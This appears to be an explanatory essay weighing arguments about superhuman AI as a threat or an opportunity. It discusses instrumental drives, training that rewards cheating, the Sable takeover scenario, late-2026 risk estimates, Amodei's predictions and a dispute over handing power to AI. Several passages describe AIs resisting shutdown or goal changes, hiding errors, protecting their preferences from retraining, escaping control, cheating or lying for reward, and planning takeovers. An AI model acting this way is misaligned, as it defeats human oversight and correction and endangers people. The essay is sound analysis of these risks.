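Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would have certain "drives", such as a drive to improve themselves. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom accepts the idea but dislikes the word. He points out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do it because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with their other goals. He argues instead that some intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

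Suppose a hospital gives an AI the goal of making its waiting list as short as possible. The AI can shorten the list only while it is running, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. It also has a reason to seek more computers and more authority over the staff, since both would help it shorten the list. Then the doctors notice that it discharges patients too early, and they decide to change its goal to making patients healthy. An AI with the new goal would let the list grow, so the current goal gives the AI a reason to hide the early discharges or block the change, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive or dominate people.

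Bostrom thinks an AI would prioritize keeping its goal over keeping any particular body, because software can copy itself. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that an AI would want to spread its copies out, so that losing one would matter less. A modest goal doesn't clearly make an AI safer. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck the count.

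Bostrom grants that an AI might change its own goals to become a partner others can trust, and that one with equally strong rivals might not find expansion worthwhile. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects more fundamentally that in this argument the goal always justifies the means. Most people who want to win at chess don't drug their opponents. An AI could have such scruples too, but someone would have to make them part of what it cares about.

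An AI can also have a reason to take power without having enough reason to try. Suppose, for illustration, that it values cooperating with humans at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It does better by cooperating if its chance of success is below 60%, and by attempting a takeover if the chance is higher. Becoming more capable can therefore change its behaviour without changing its goals. Bostrom likewise describes an AI that behaves well because good behaviour serves its goal, but would turn on people as soon as it expected to do better without them.

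### What training selects for

Soares says that engineers grow modern AIs rather than build them. They set up a process that repeatedly adjusts roughly a trillion numbers to improve the system's outputs. They understand the process but not what the numbers end up doing. When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can usually trace the fault to a line of code and change it, but a language model has no line of code that states its goal.

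It is hard to train an AI to have a particular goal, because several goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose people train an AI by rewarding answers they approve of. An AI whose goal is to tell the truth will do well, but so will one whose goal is to win approval or get a high score. As long as people can check every answer, all three behave alike and training doesn't favour any of them. But when a false answer is more convincing than the true one, training favours the AIs that seek approval or a high score, because they give the false answer.

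Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which favoured humans who left many descendants. Selection produced humans who like sweet food and sex, and who invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. The comparison shows that a selection process can produce goals different from what it selected for. I think it is a weaker guide to how often this would happen with AI, because engineers, unlike evolution, can look at the results and change what they reward.

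Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (training AIs on people's ratings), offers more direct evidence. He now runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself. In lectures presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that today's training produces AIs that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the AIs sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. One of his examples is the attack on the company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing.

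Most of the argument's weight rests on this premise. Without it, an AI with an unwanted goal is merely one of many possible minds.

### Winning, and having no second try

*The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. Human brains had to fit through the birth canal, but engineers face no such limit. It also claims that once AI can do a task at all, it typically far surpasses humans immediately or very soon afterwards. A commenter replied that this seemed false of chess, Go, mathematics and writing code, among other things. The commenter has a point about speed, since chess programs took decades to get from playing legal moves to beating the world champion. But the fourth premise requires only that AI eventually gets far ahead, though slower progress would give people more time to prepare.

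AIs might not need to be much cleverer than people to be a threat. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could outnumber humans and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company that has just trained one can usually run a great many copies. Christiano expects AIs to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons, and thinks shutting them down would be harder than it sounds.

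The argument does depend on the AIs coordinating, though, and AIs with conflicting goals might inform on each other. The fourth premise is also much more plausible for an AI that no longer needs people to run its power stations.

The fifth premise is that engineers can't make superhuman AI safe by learning from its failures, the way they make aircraft safer by investigating crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers can only practise on AIs that are too weak to take over, so their methods have to work the first time on one that is strong enough. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, is less pessimistic. In an interview that Reed (2026) summarises, he says that companies' alignment plans might work, but that we lack compelling evidence that they will keep working when AI goes from human-level to superhuman.

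Many failures would be reversible. An AI might obtain its reward and pursue nothing further, or people might notice the problem in time to act. The premise applies to the first failure of an AI that could win.

### The story of Sable

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about an AI called Sable. The company Galvanic runs Sable on an enormous number of chips for one night to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Sable is brilliant at this, but training has left it with strange preferences that nobody at Galvanic chose or noticed. The story's opening illustrates the premises about independent goals and about training.

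During the night, Sable works out that it could get more of what it wants if it had more resources and Galvanic were not in charge. It also knows that Galvanic will use the night's work to train it further, so it thinks in ways that will protect its preferences from that training. These steps illustrate the convergence on power, including the wish to avoid correction.

Galvanic then puts Sable to work for customers, and a copy escapes the company's control. The copy gets money and computers and recruits people to do jobs for it. Later it causes a pandemic whose survivors develop cancers. Humanity turns to AI for treatments, gives it more computing power and builds robots to do the work of the sick and the dead. The scenario illustrates how an AI could win a conflict that most people don't know they are in. Sable eventually becomes far more intelligent, no longer needs humans and uses the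 Earth for its own purposes. Humanity dies out before it can learn from the mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict the ending of this scenario but not the route to it, much as someone might predict that a grandmaster will win without predicting the moves. They present the particular steps, such as the night of mathematics, the escape and the disease, as one way among many to reach that ending.

So a critic can't refute the book by showing that the pandemic wouldn't work. But the story does depend on training failing to give Sable the preferences Galvanic wanted. Every version of the story also has to get the AI through the period when it still needs people, and the longer that period lasts, the more chances people have to catch it.

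### The warnings of November 2026

The book gives no date, but two well-known researchers gave dates in November 2026. Their warnings followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that measures what AIs can do, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AIs about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

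In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress matters more than it sounds. She works at METR, but she took no part in the study and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If software alone explains the doubling, software must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
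2. Finding better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work. Going two to three times as fast on the same computers therefore takes four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today may be about ten.

Staff at Anthropic informally report a figure of about 12. Cotra writes that if better AIs keep multiplying the work that goes into the next ones, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, though she calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. Mother Jones also quotes her as expecting that AIs produced by this feedback loop could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict", but the quote doesn't address their goals.

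Christiano gave his three lectures in Toronto, starting on 9 November, and then gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AIs pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them, even the American president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) covers his second lecture, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes the interview at length.

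| Christiano's claim | Time span | Condition | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High risk" of a takeover | 3 years | Allows for realistic policy responses | First lecture |
| "Meaningful risk" of a takeover | 6 to 12 months | None stated | First lecture |
| "Material risk" of a takeover | 6 to 18 months | None stated | Second lecture |
| About a 50% chance of a takeover | None stated | Developers take the fastest and easiest route | First lecture |
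| More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk | 1 year | None stated | Interview |
| Significantly more than a 10% risk | 1 year | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much | Interview |
| About a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence | 1 year | Development continues on its current path without slowing | Interview |

Christiano says he has no quantitative model and that any such number expresses a subjective opinion. The numbers are consistent, though. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, multiplied by a 50% chance that it takes over, is about 17%, which matches "significantly more than 10%" if the takeover follows quickly.

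His estimate had also risen. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), citing Gizmodo, reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. "More like 10% than 1%" is too vague to show exactly how far the 4% figure rose. He changed his mind because of recent AI work in mathematics and computer science, and then the METR report.

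Cotra and Christiano are more alarmed than most people in an already alarmed field. Mother Jones calls the idea that a government could be overthrown by May 2027 an outlier, and reports that most people who worry about such risks still expect the extreme ones to be a few years away. Their warnings shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence, because the two are married, according to Mother Jones, and, more importantly, both rely heavily on the same METR report.

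The closest to them is Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. In a separate post, Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Lifland and his colleagues expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, an AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the probability of that below 50% and thinks passing a point of no return in 2027 is realistic but unlikely. Before the METR report, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Patel, in *Ryan Greenblatt*, that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031.

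Others estimate the chances of different events. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic sees more than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. In the same article, the physicist Max Tegmark puts the chance of losing control over the next few decades at "way above 50%" if the race goes completely unchecked. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is a not unreasonable estimate, while the AI researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible scenario for extinction in the near term. Someone could agree with Marcus about extinction and still agree with Christiano about a takeover.

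### Wouldn't a superhuman AI see that this was wrong?

If there are moral truths, as many philosophers believe, a superhuman AI should discover them, since it would be better than us at discovering truths. Perhaps nobody can fully understand that an act is wrong without having some motive to avoid it. If so, the AI would drop its absurd goal for the same reason it drops a false belief.

Bostrom's reply allows that moral truths may exist. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly. Similarly, an AI could plan superbly but lack whatever faculty makes moral truths motivating, or have another desire strong enough to override them. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014)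 notes that this argument relies on the possibility of stable, overwhelming final goals.

I think the reply refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees goodness. It doesn't show that the AIs people actually build will be indifferent to morality; that conclusion also depends on the argument's premise about training.

### Haven't AIs already learned our values?

Many people now find Bostrom's example of a sand-counting AI dated. Companies train language models on a vast amount of human writing, and the models can usually tell what a person means and what most people would think of it. On this view, an AI that starts from human writing would not have goals picked at random from all possible goals, and would by default turn out fairly human.

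Those who expect a threat reply that knowing about values is different from having them. A successful fraudster knows what honest people want. A model that learns from human writing also learns to imitate the fraudsters in it. Developers now follow this initial training with much more training on scored tasks, which Christiano thinks is the source of the problem. An AI could begin with decent habits and then learn during this later training that cheating earns higher scores.

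The objection still weakens the argument somewhat, because it makes it more likely that an AI would care about people to some extent. The question then is whether partly human goals are good enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think they aren't, because a very powerful AI would push the mistaken part of its goals to extremes. That is plausible for an AI that maximises one quantity, but much less obvious for one with many goals that limit each other, as most people's do.

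### Could anything prove the argument wrong?

A critic might say that no AI behavior could count against this case, because its defenders treat misbehavior as evidence of danger and good behavior as a sign that the AI is biding its time.

Some observations would count against the argument, though easy tests can't settle it because a clever rogue AI would pass them too. The premise about training would be harder to defend if researchers could read an AI's goals from its internals and kept finding the intended ones, or if AIs stayed honest even when they had good reason to think they would gain by cheating and nobody would catch them.

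Waiting to see whether dated forecasts of an AI takeover come true is a poor way to test the theory that superhuman AI would be a threat by default. It risks the catastrophe itself, and a year without a takeover can provide little evidence. Suppose you think two estimates of the chance of a takeover in the next year, 10% and 1%, are equally likely to be right. If the year passes without one, your confidence in the 10% estimate should fall only from 50% to about 48%, because both estimates made that outcome very likely.

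The claims about speed are easier to test. If acceleration compounds as Cotra fears, measurements in 2027 should show AI progressing at well over twice its old rate. If the rate holds steady, she and Christiano will have been wrong about the timing, though that wouldn't refute the five premises. Outsiders can't yet test this properly because Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has published richer data on its own models and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one.

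## The case for superhuman AI as an opportunity, and what a benevolent one would be

If AI is speeding up its own development as fast as Cotra fears, it may soon speed up everything else that depends on research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks most people underestimate how good this could be, just as they underestimate the risks. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes the world 5 to 10 years after what he calls powerful AI arrives, if everything goes right. His predictions assume that somebody has solved alignment, so evidence that alignment is hard makes them less likely to come true but doesn't refute them.

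The hopeful view starts from the idea that many of the worst things in human life continue because nobody knows how to stop them or too few people have the skill to. For example, nobody knows how to prevent Alzheimer's disease, and many conditions that doctors can treat still kill people in countries with few doctors. A superhuman AI would help with the shortages of both knowledge and skilled people. It could do research better than the best scientists, and its owner could run another copy for the price of the computing power, whereas raising and training a human scientist takes about 25 years.

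Some problems don't fit this pattern. A good measles vaccine has existed since the 1960s, yet measles still kills about 100,000 people a year, mostly because of poverty, war and distrust. But the hopeful view requires only that knowledge and skilled work can solve enough of the large problems.

A benevolent AI could also make other existential catastrophes less likely. It might design a vaccine against a new pathogen within days, or help rival governments verify each other's compliance with an arms treaty. If other causes of existential catastrophe have a combined chance of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving the next thousand years. Cutting the risk to 0.001% a year would raise this to 99%. So even someone who cares only about survival has a reason not to delay a benevolent AI.

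### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei defines powerful AI as an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and can use anything a person can operate through a computer, including laboratory robots. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

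He doesn't expect such a country to transform the world within days, because he thinks five things limit what intelligence can do.

- The outside world has its own speed. Mice don't age faster because a cleverer scientist is watching them.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, a vast increase in computing power lets you see only slightly further ahead.
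- People impose limits through laws, habits and refusals, and an aligned AI would respect many of these.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time. For example, it might invent a test on cells that replaces a slow experiment on animals.

Amodei's main claim is that AI could give us the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He argues that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drive more than half of progress in the field and come about once a year. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Scientists also make many of them later than they could have. They knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. More talent should therefore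 bring such discoveries sooner, and he guesses that AI could make them at least ten times as often.

Even millions of AI geniuses might speed up research only tenfold, because some steps can't be hurried. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with eight spent thinking and organising and two spent waiting for results in cells, animals and patients. If AI cut the eight years to nothing, the drug would still take two years, a fivefold speedup. But the AIs could develop a hundred drugs at once, so overall progress could speed up by more than that. This is roughly why Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, but is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten.

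Clinical trials are an obstacle, but Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need a huge study to detect any benefit. The number of patients a trial needs generally falls with the square of the effect size, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many patients. A larger effect helps much less with detecting side effects that are rare or take years to appear.

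He then makes specific predictions.

| Area | Prediction for the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Amodei's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Wiping them out everywhere also depends on reducing poverty |
| Cancer | Cases and deaths fall by 95% or more | Some rare, stubborn cancers may remain |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases, and cures for many people who already have one | Diseases that affect much of the body may last longest |
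| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most of it | Conditions that come from the brain's structure may be harder |
| Lifespan | Doubles to about 150 years | It may be too early to know whether this has worked |

The cancer prediction goes beyond the trend Amodei cites. Death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year, and a century at that rate would cut them by about 87%. A cut of 95% would take almost 150 years. The lifespan prediction has a weaker basis. Life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, mainly because far fewer children died. Living to 150 would require slowing ageing, which nobody has shown how to do in humans. He acknowledges the difference but trusts the long trend.

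He is less confident outside medicine. He hopes AI can bring very fast growth to poor countries, but corruption and weak institutions are obstacles. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace, since it can help both sides of a conflict and would make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI and then share the benefits with countries that join it. That part of his essay is closer to a prescriptive scenario than a forecast.

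Much of the medical progress may not need superhuman AI. The guest on the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* rejects the promise that superintelligence will cure the disease, but believes AI could revolutionize medicine if people built it the right way. Amodei would probably reply that a narrow system speeds up one step of research, while he is counting on an AI that does nearly everything a biologist does. If he is right about which parts of research take the most time, narrow systems would bring some of the same cures, but later.

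### What AI had achieved by late 2026

When Amodei wrote, his best example was AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts protein shapes. Its creators had just won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, and laboratory experiments had confirmed many of its predictions. The most striking results since then have come from mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that describes how prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. In August 2026, after Claude made progress on a related question, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument.

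Such a check shows only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody also has to confirm that this statement matches the real problem. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof the next day. They used several independent checkers, so a fault in one would not have let a false proof through. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines.

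Other results are less settled. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge also claims a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker version in October. Two more results concern the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* covers one from OpenAI, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* covers the other.

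| Result | Who and when (2026) | State of independent checking |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude, 20 November | Two organisations have certified it |
| General version | Alpöge and Claude, 20 November | The certificate doesn't cover it |
| Weaker version | OpenAI, 6 October | It follows from the Riemann hypothesis, so it is true even if OpenAI's own proof has a flaw |
| Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI, September | Mathematicians thought it appeared correct but had not fully vetted it by 20 November |
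| Stronger Navier–Stokes result | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, 20 November | It depends on a numerical certificate they had not released in late November |

The work also allows a rough comparison with human speed. A news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* describes a rival draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI. Alpöge and Claude seem to have taken months. A speed-up of that size fits Amodei's guess, but it is only one case, and mathematicians are still checking Masullo's draft. Alpöge also chose the approach that Claude followed, so the result doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

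Pure mathematics is close to the most favorable case for Amodei's argument, because it involves no patients, slow experiments or missing data. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence that AI can supply rare intellectual ability, but weak evidence about how much that ability would speed up medicine. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* also raises the possibility that such skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. A better test of AI's effect on medicine would be whether several AI-designed drugs pass large trials much sooner than usual.

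People on the other side can use the proof too. In the same article, Yudkowsky compares it to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of enriched uranium.

### Tools, advisers, guardians and rulers

People who agree that superhuman AI could do great good may still disagree about what role it should have. Suppose a laboratory is about to create a virus that could kill most of humanity.

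- A tool does what its owner says. If the laboratory owns it, it helps to make the virus.
- An adviser explains what the virus would do and recommends stopping, but the humans decide.
- A guardian leaves people alone nearly all the time but steps in to stop the virus.
- A ruler already runs the laboratories, along with most other things, and would never have allowed the project.

The tool is obedient rather than benevolent. The other three need good goals of their own. Their mistakes matter more as their power grows, since people can ignore an adviser that misunderstands human welfare but not a ruler that does.

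In practice, the boundaries are less clear. If an adviser is nearly always right, ministers will rarely get into trouble for following it but will have to explain every failure that follows from overruling it. After some years they may only be signing its decisions. A guardian must be strong enough to stop any laboratory or army on Earth, so it has nearly as much power as a ruler. People living under it depend on its willingness to keep using that power sparingly.

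### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark describes twelve possible futures after the development of advanced AI, including some in which nobody ever builds superhuman AI. How well people live in several of these futures, and what counts as a loss, is partly a matter of judgement.

| Scenario | Who is in control | Do humans live well? | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Nobody overall. Property rights govern humans, enhanced humans and AIs | Those who own property do, while it remains secure | Most of their influence, and any guarantee of safety |
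| Benevolent dictator | One AI, openly | Mostly yes, without disease, poverty or crime | Self-government and privacy |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans and enhanced humans, with no superhuman AI | Yes, on a guaranteed income | Private property, and what superhuman AI could add |
| Gatekeeper | Humans, except that an AI stops anyone from building another superhuman AI | It depends on how they run things | Much technological progress |
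| Protector god | An AI that hides its existence | Fairly well, but the AI leaves some suffering in place to stay hidden | The truth about who is in charge |
| Enslaved god | The humans who control a confined AI | It depends on those humans | Safety if the AI escapes, and a clear conscience if it can suffer |
| Conquerors | AIs | No, they are extinct | Everything |
| Descendants | AIs that humans regard as their heirs | The last generations do | The future of their species |
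| Zookeeper | One AI | They are safe but mostly unhappy | Freedom and dignity |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state that bans research into superhuman AI | Some do | Privacy, free inquiry and progress |
| Reversion | Humans in simple farming communities | Some do, but life is hard | Modern technology, including medicine |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | No, they are extinct | Everything |

Superhuman AI exists in eight of these futures. Humans stay fully in control in only one of them, the enslaved god, which is the tool from the list above.

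The benevolent dictator is the clearest example of a ruler. Tegmark imagines that it divides the Earth into sectors with different ways of life, including one for religious people, one for people who want to learn and one for pleasure. Anyone can move between them. The AI bans weapons, harm to others and rival AIs everywhere, and watches everyone to enforce this. The inhabitants have more choice about their own lives than almost anyone today, but no vote on the rules. Some resent the surveillance or find their lives hollow.

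The gatekeeper and the protector god are two kinds of guardian. Because the gatekeeper does only one thing, it allows wars and famines it could have prevented. The protector god does more good, but only by deceiving everyone. Someone who thinks people are entitled to know who governs them might prefer the dictator.

### Benevolent by whose standards?

An AI can't act for the good of humans without some standard of what is good for them, and people disagree about that. Writing down a standard doesn't solve the problem, because it would probably leave something out and would impose its writers' opinions on everyone else. Rival groups would also have a strong reason to fight over who got to write it.

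Yudkowsky proposed a way round this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instruction but defeat his purpose. Yudkowsky argues that an AI should likewise work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

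It would do this in roughly three steps.

1. It models people and works out how their wishes would change under these improvements.
2. It looks for wishes that converge, taking account of how strongly people would hold them and how uncertain the prediction is.
3. It acts on those wishes and leaves people alone where they would still disagree. A strong objection from a minority can block something that a majority only mildly wants.

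Suppose two religious groups each want an AI to convert the other by force. If they knew more, they might still disagree about God but agree that nobody should convert anyone by force. The AI would then enforce that rule and let them settle their own religious beliefs. Neither group would have to win control of the AI's goals beforehand.

Yudkowsky's proposal has several problems. People's wishes might not converge on much, in which case the AI would do little. The result might depend on the order in which the imagined people learned things, and there may be no correct order. Somebody also has to decide whose wishes count. If only living humans count, animals matter only as much as humans would want them to. The method also can't be used until engineers can make an AI pursue a goal they have chosen, so it doesn't solve the training problem from the previous section. Yudkowsky later wrote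 that the proposal was too ambitious a goal for the first superhuman AI.

Much of what Amodei wants from AI doesn't require a full theory of benevolence. He points out that it is easy to argue that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, and almost every moral tradition agrees, so an AI that cured malaria would be benevolent by nearly any standard. It is harder to say how many children people may have, or whether to end farming that makes animals suffer. An AI that ruled us would have to answer such questions, while one that only advised us could leave them to us.

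### Making mistaken values permanent

If the British government had built a superhuman AI in 1700 and given it the values of the time, it would probably have protected slavery and might still be doing so. An AI that keeps its goals and can't lose a conflict could make its makers' moral mistakes permanent. This could be an existential catastrophe by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, even if the AI also cured every disease.

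One option is to let the AI improve its values. Bostrom thinks its ethics should be better than ours, just as ours are better than those of people who accepted slavery. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disagrees. He would feel safer with an AI that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out its own.

Davis has a point, because we could see the faults in a fixed code before building the AI but might not be able to follow the AI's later reasoning. However, his choice of 1700 would have looked much worse to the people enslaved under that code.

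Humans could keep the power to correct the AI instead. That protects against the first mistake but lets whoever holds the power make another, perhaps worse one. Requiring broad agreement for each change would make abuse harder, but it would also slow down good corrections. Humans could also use the AI only against urgent dangers at first and put off anything irreversible. This favours an adviser or a narrow guardian over a ruler. It would allow some harm that a ruler with the right values would have prevented, but it would give humans a chance to discover if the AI's values are wrong.

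### Agency and purpose

Even an AI with the right values might leave people with nothing useful to do. If it acted as a guardian or ruler, people could lose their agency, meaning a share in deciding what happens. Even if it were an obedient tool, it could do everything better than people and so leave them without a purpose, meaning something worthwhile to work towards.

Amodei isn't very worried that superhuman AI would leave people without purpose. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and he enjoys trying to get faster at biking up a mountain even though someone else is much faster. Similarly, millions of people still play chess decades after computers became better than the world champion. He finds the economic problem harder, because in the long run AI could become so cheap and so good at everything that people could no longer earn a living by working. He expects that society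 would then have to reorganise the economy.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom takes the worry about purpose further than Amodei does. He calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy, because people could still exercise, study, garden and raise children. He also imagines deep redundancy, in which technology makes even these efforts unnecessary, though people could still choose to make them. A pill would keep you as fit as running does, a machine could put knowledge directly into your brain, and a robot would be a better parent than you are.

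Bostrom doesn't conclude that such a life would be bad. People would still have pleasure and rich experiences, and could do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes. Someone who decides to climb a mountain without help has to climb it themselves, whatever machines can do. And some purposes depend on who carries them out. If you promised a dying friend that you would finish her book, you wouldn't keep the promise by having an AI write it.

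These replies answer the concern about losing purpose fairly well. Anyone who values struggling against real danger or need would still lose something, though a parent whose child has leukaemia would gladly give up that struggle. The replies are much less effective against the concern about losing agency, because a person can have absorbing hobbies and close friends but no influence over how the world is run.

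### The dispute over a handover

In November 2026, AI companies quarrelled publicly over human agency. Early in the month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that losing all control over our future in return for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

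Three days later, the news site Axios, relying mainly on unnamed sources, reported that many people at Anthropic held such a view. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the report said some employees associated with Amodei agreed that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Axios also cited a several-year-old Anthropic slide that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026).

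Amodei answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called handing government over to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that supporters of autocracy have always claimed it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, but that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same argument applies to rule by AI. He distinguished governing the world from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favours automating many tasks but would limit some uses, especially AI building its own successors. He added that rival companies sell much the same products while repeating slogans about human control.

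Amodei's older writing supports both sides to some extent. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he says that governments shouldn't turn their economic policy over to an AI and that he isn't proposing to replace judges. But he also considers a future economy in which AI systems give resources to humans based on what the AIs think they should reward. This is one of several possibilities he offers, and he says all of them have many problems. The Straits Times also quotes his late-2024 prediction that AIs "will be the leaders" and will order humans around.

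OpenAI's Dean Ball told Axios that the expectation of a handover is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that only some of the people who hold it think a handover would be good. The published evidence suggests that some Anthropic staff expect a handover and that some welcome it, but it doesn't show that Anthropic or any other leading company has decided to bring one about. Amodei's statement is hard to reconcile with such a decision.

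A company could still cause a handover without planning one. An AI developing a single cancer drug is clearly doing a task rather than governing, but the distinction is much less clear once AIs do most of the work of ministries, banks and armies, as in Slow Capture and Trusted Servant. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's plan is really "No Plan". Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such an AI at all, and that Amodei has already decided this for everyone else.

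Amodei gives one specific limit in his reply to Axios, saying that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. The Straits Times notes that he doesn't say where the line should be. Anthropic reports in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

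## The case that human choices decide the outcome: AI 2027 and AI 2040

Some people think a small number of human choices, such as how much a company lets an AI design its successor, will settle whether superhuman AI brings a catastrophe or a good future. They usually accept much of the argument that superhuman AI is a threat by default, but they think governments and companies could still act differently, and that it is possible to say roughly when and how.

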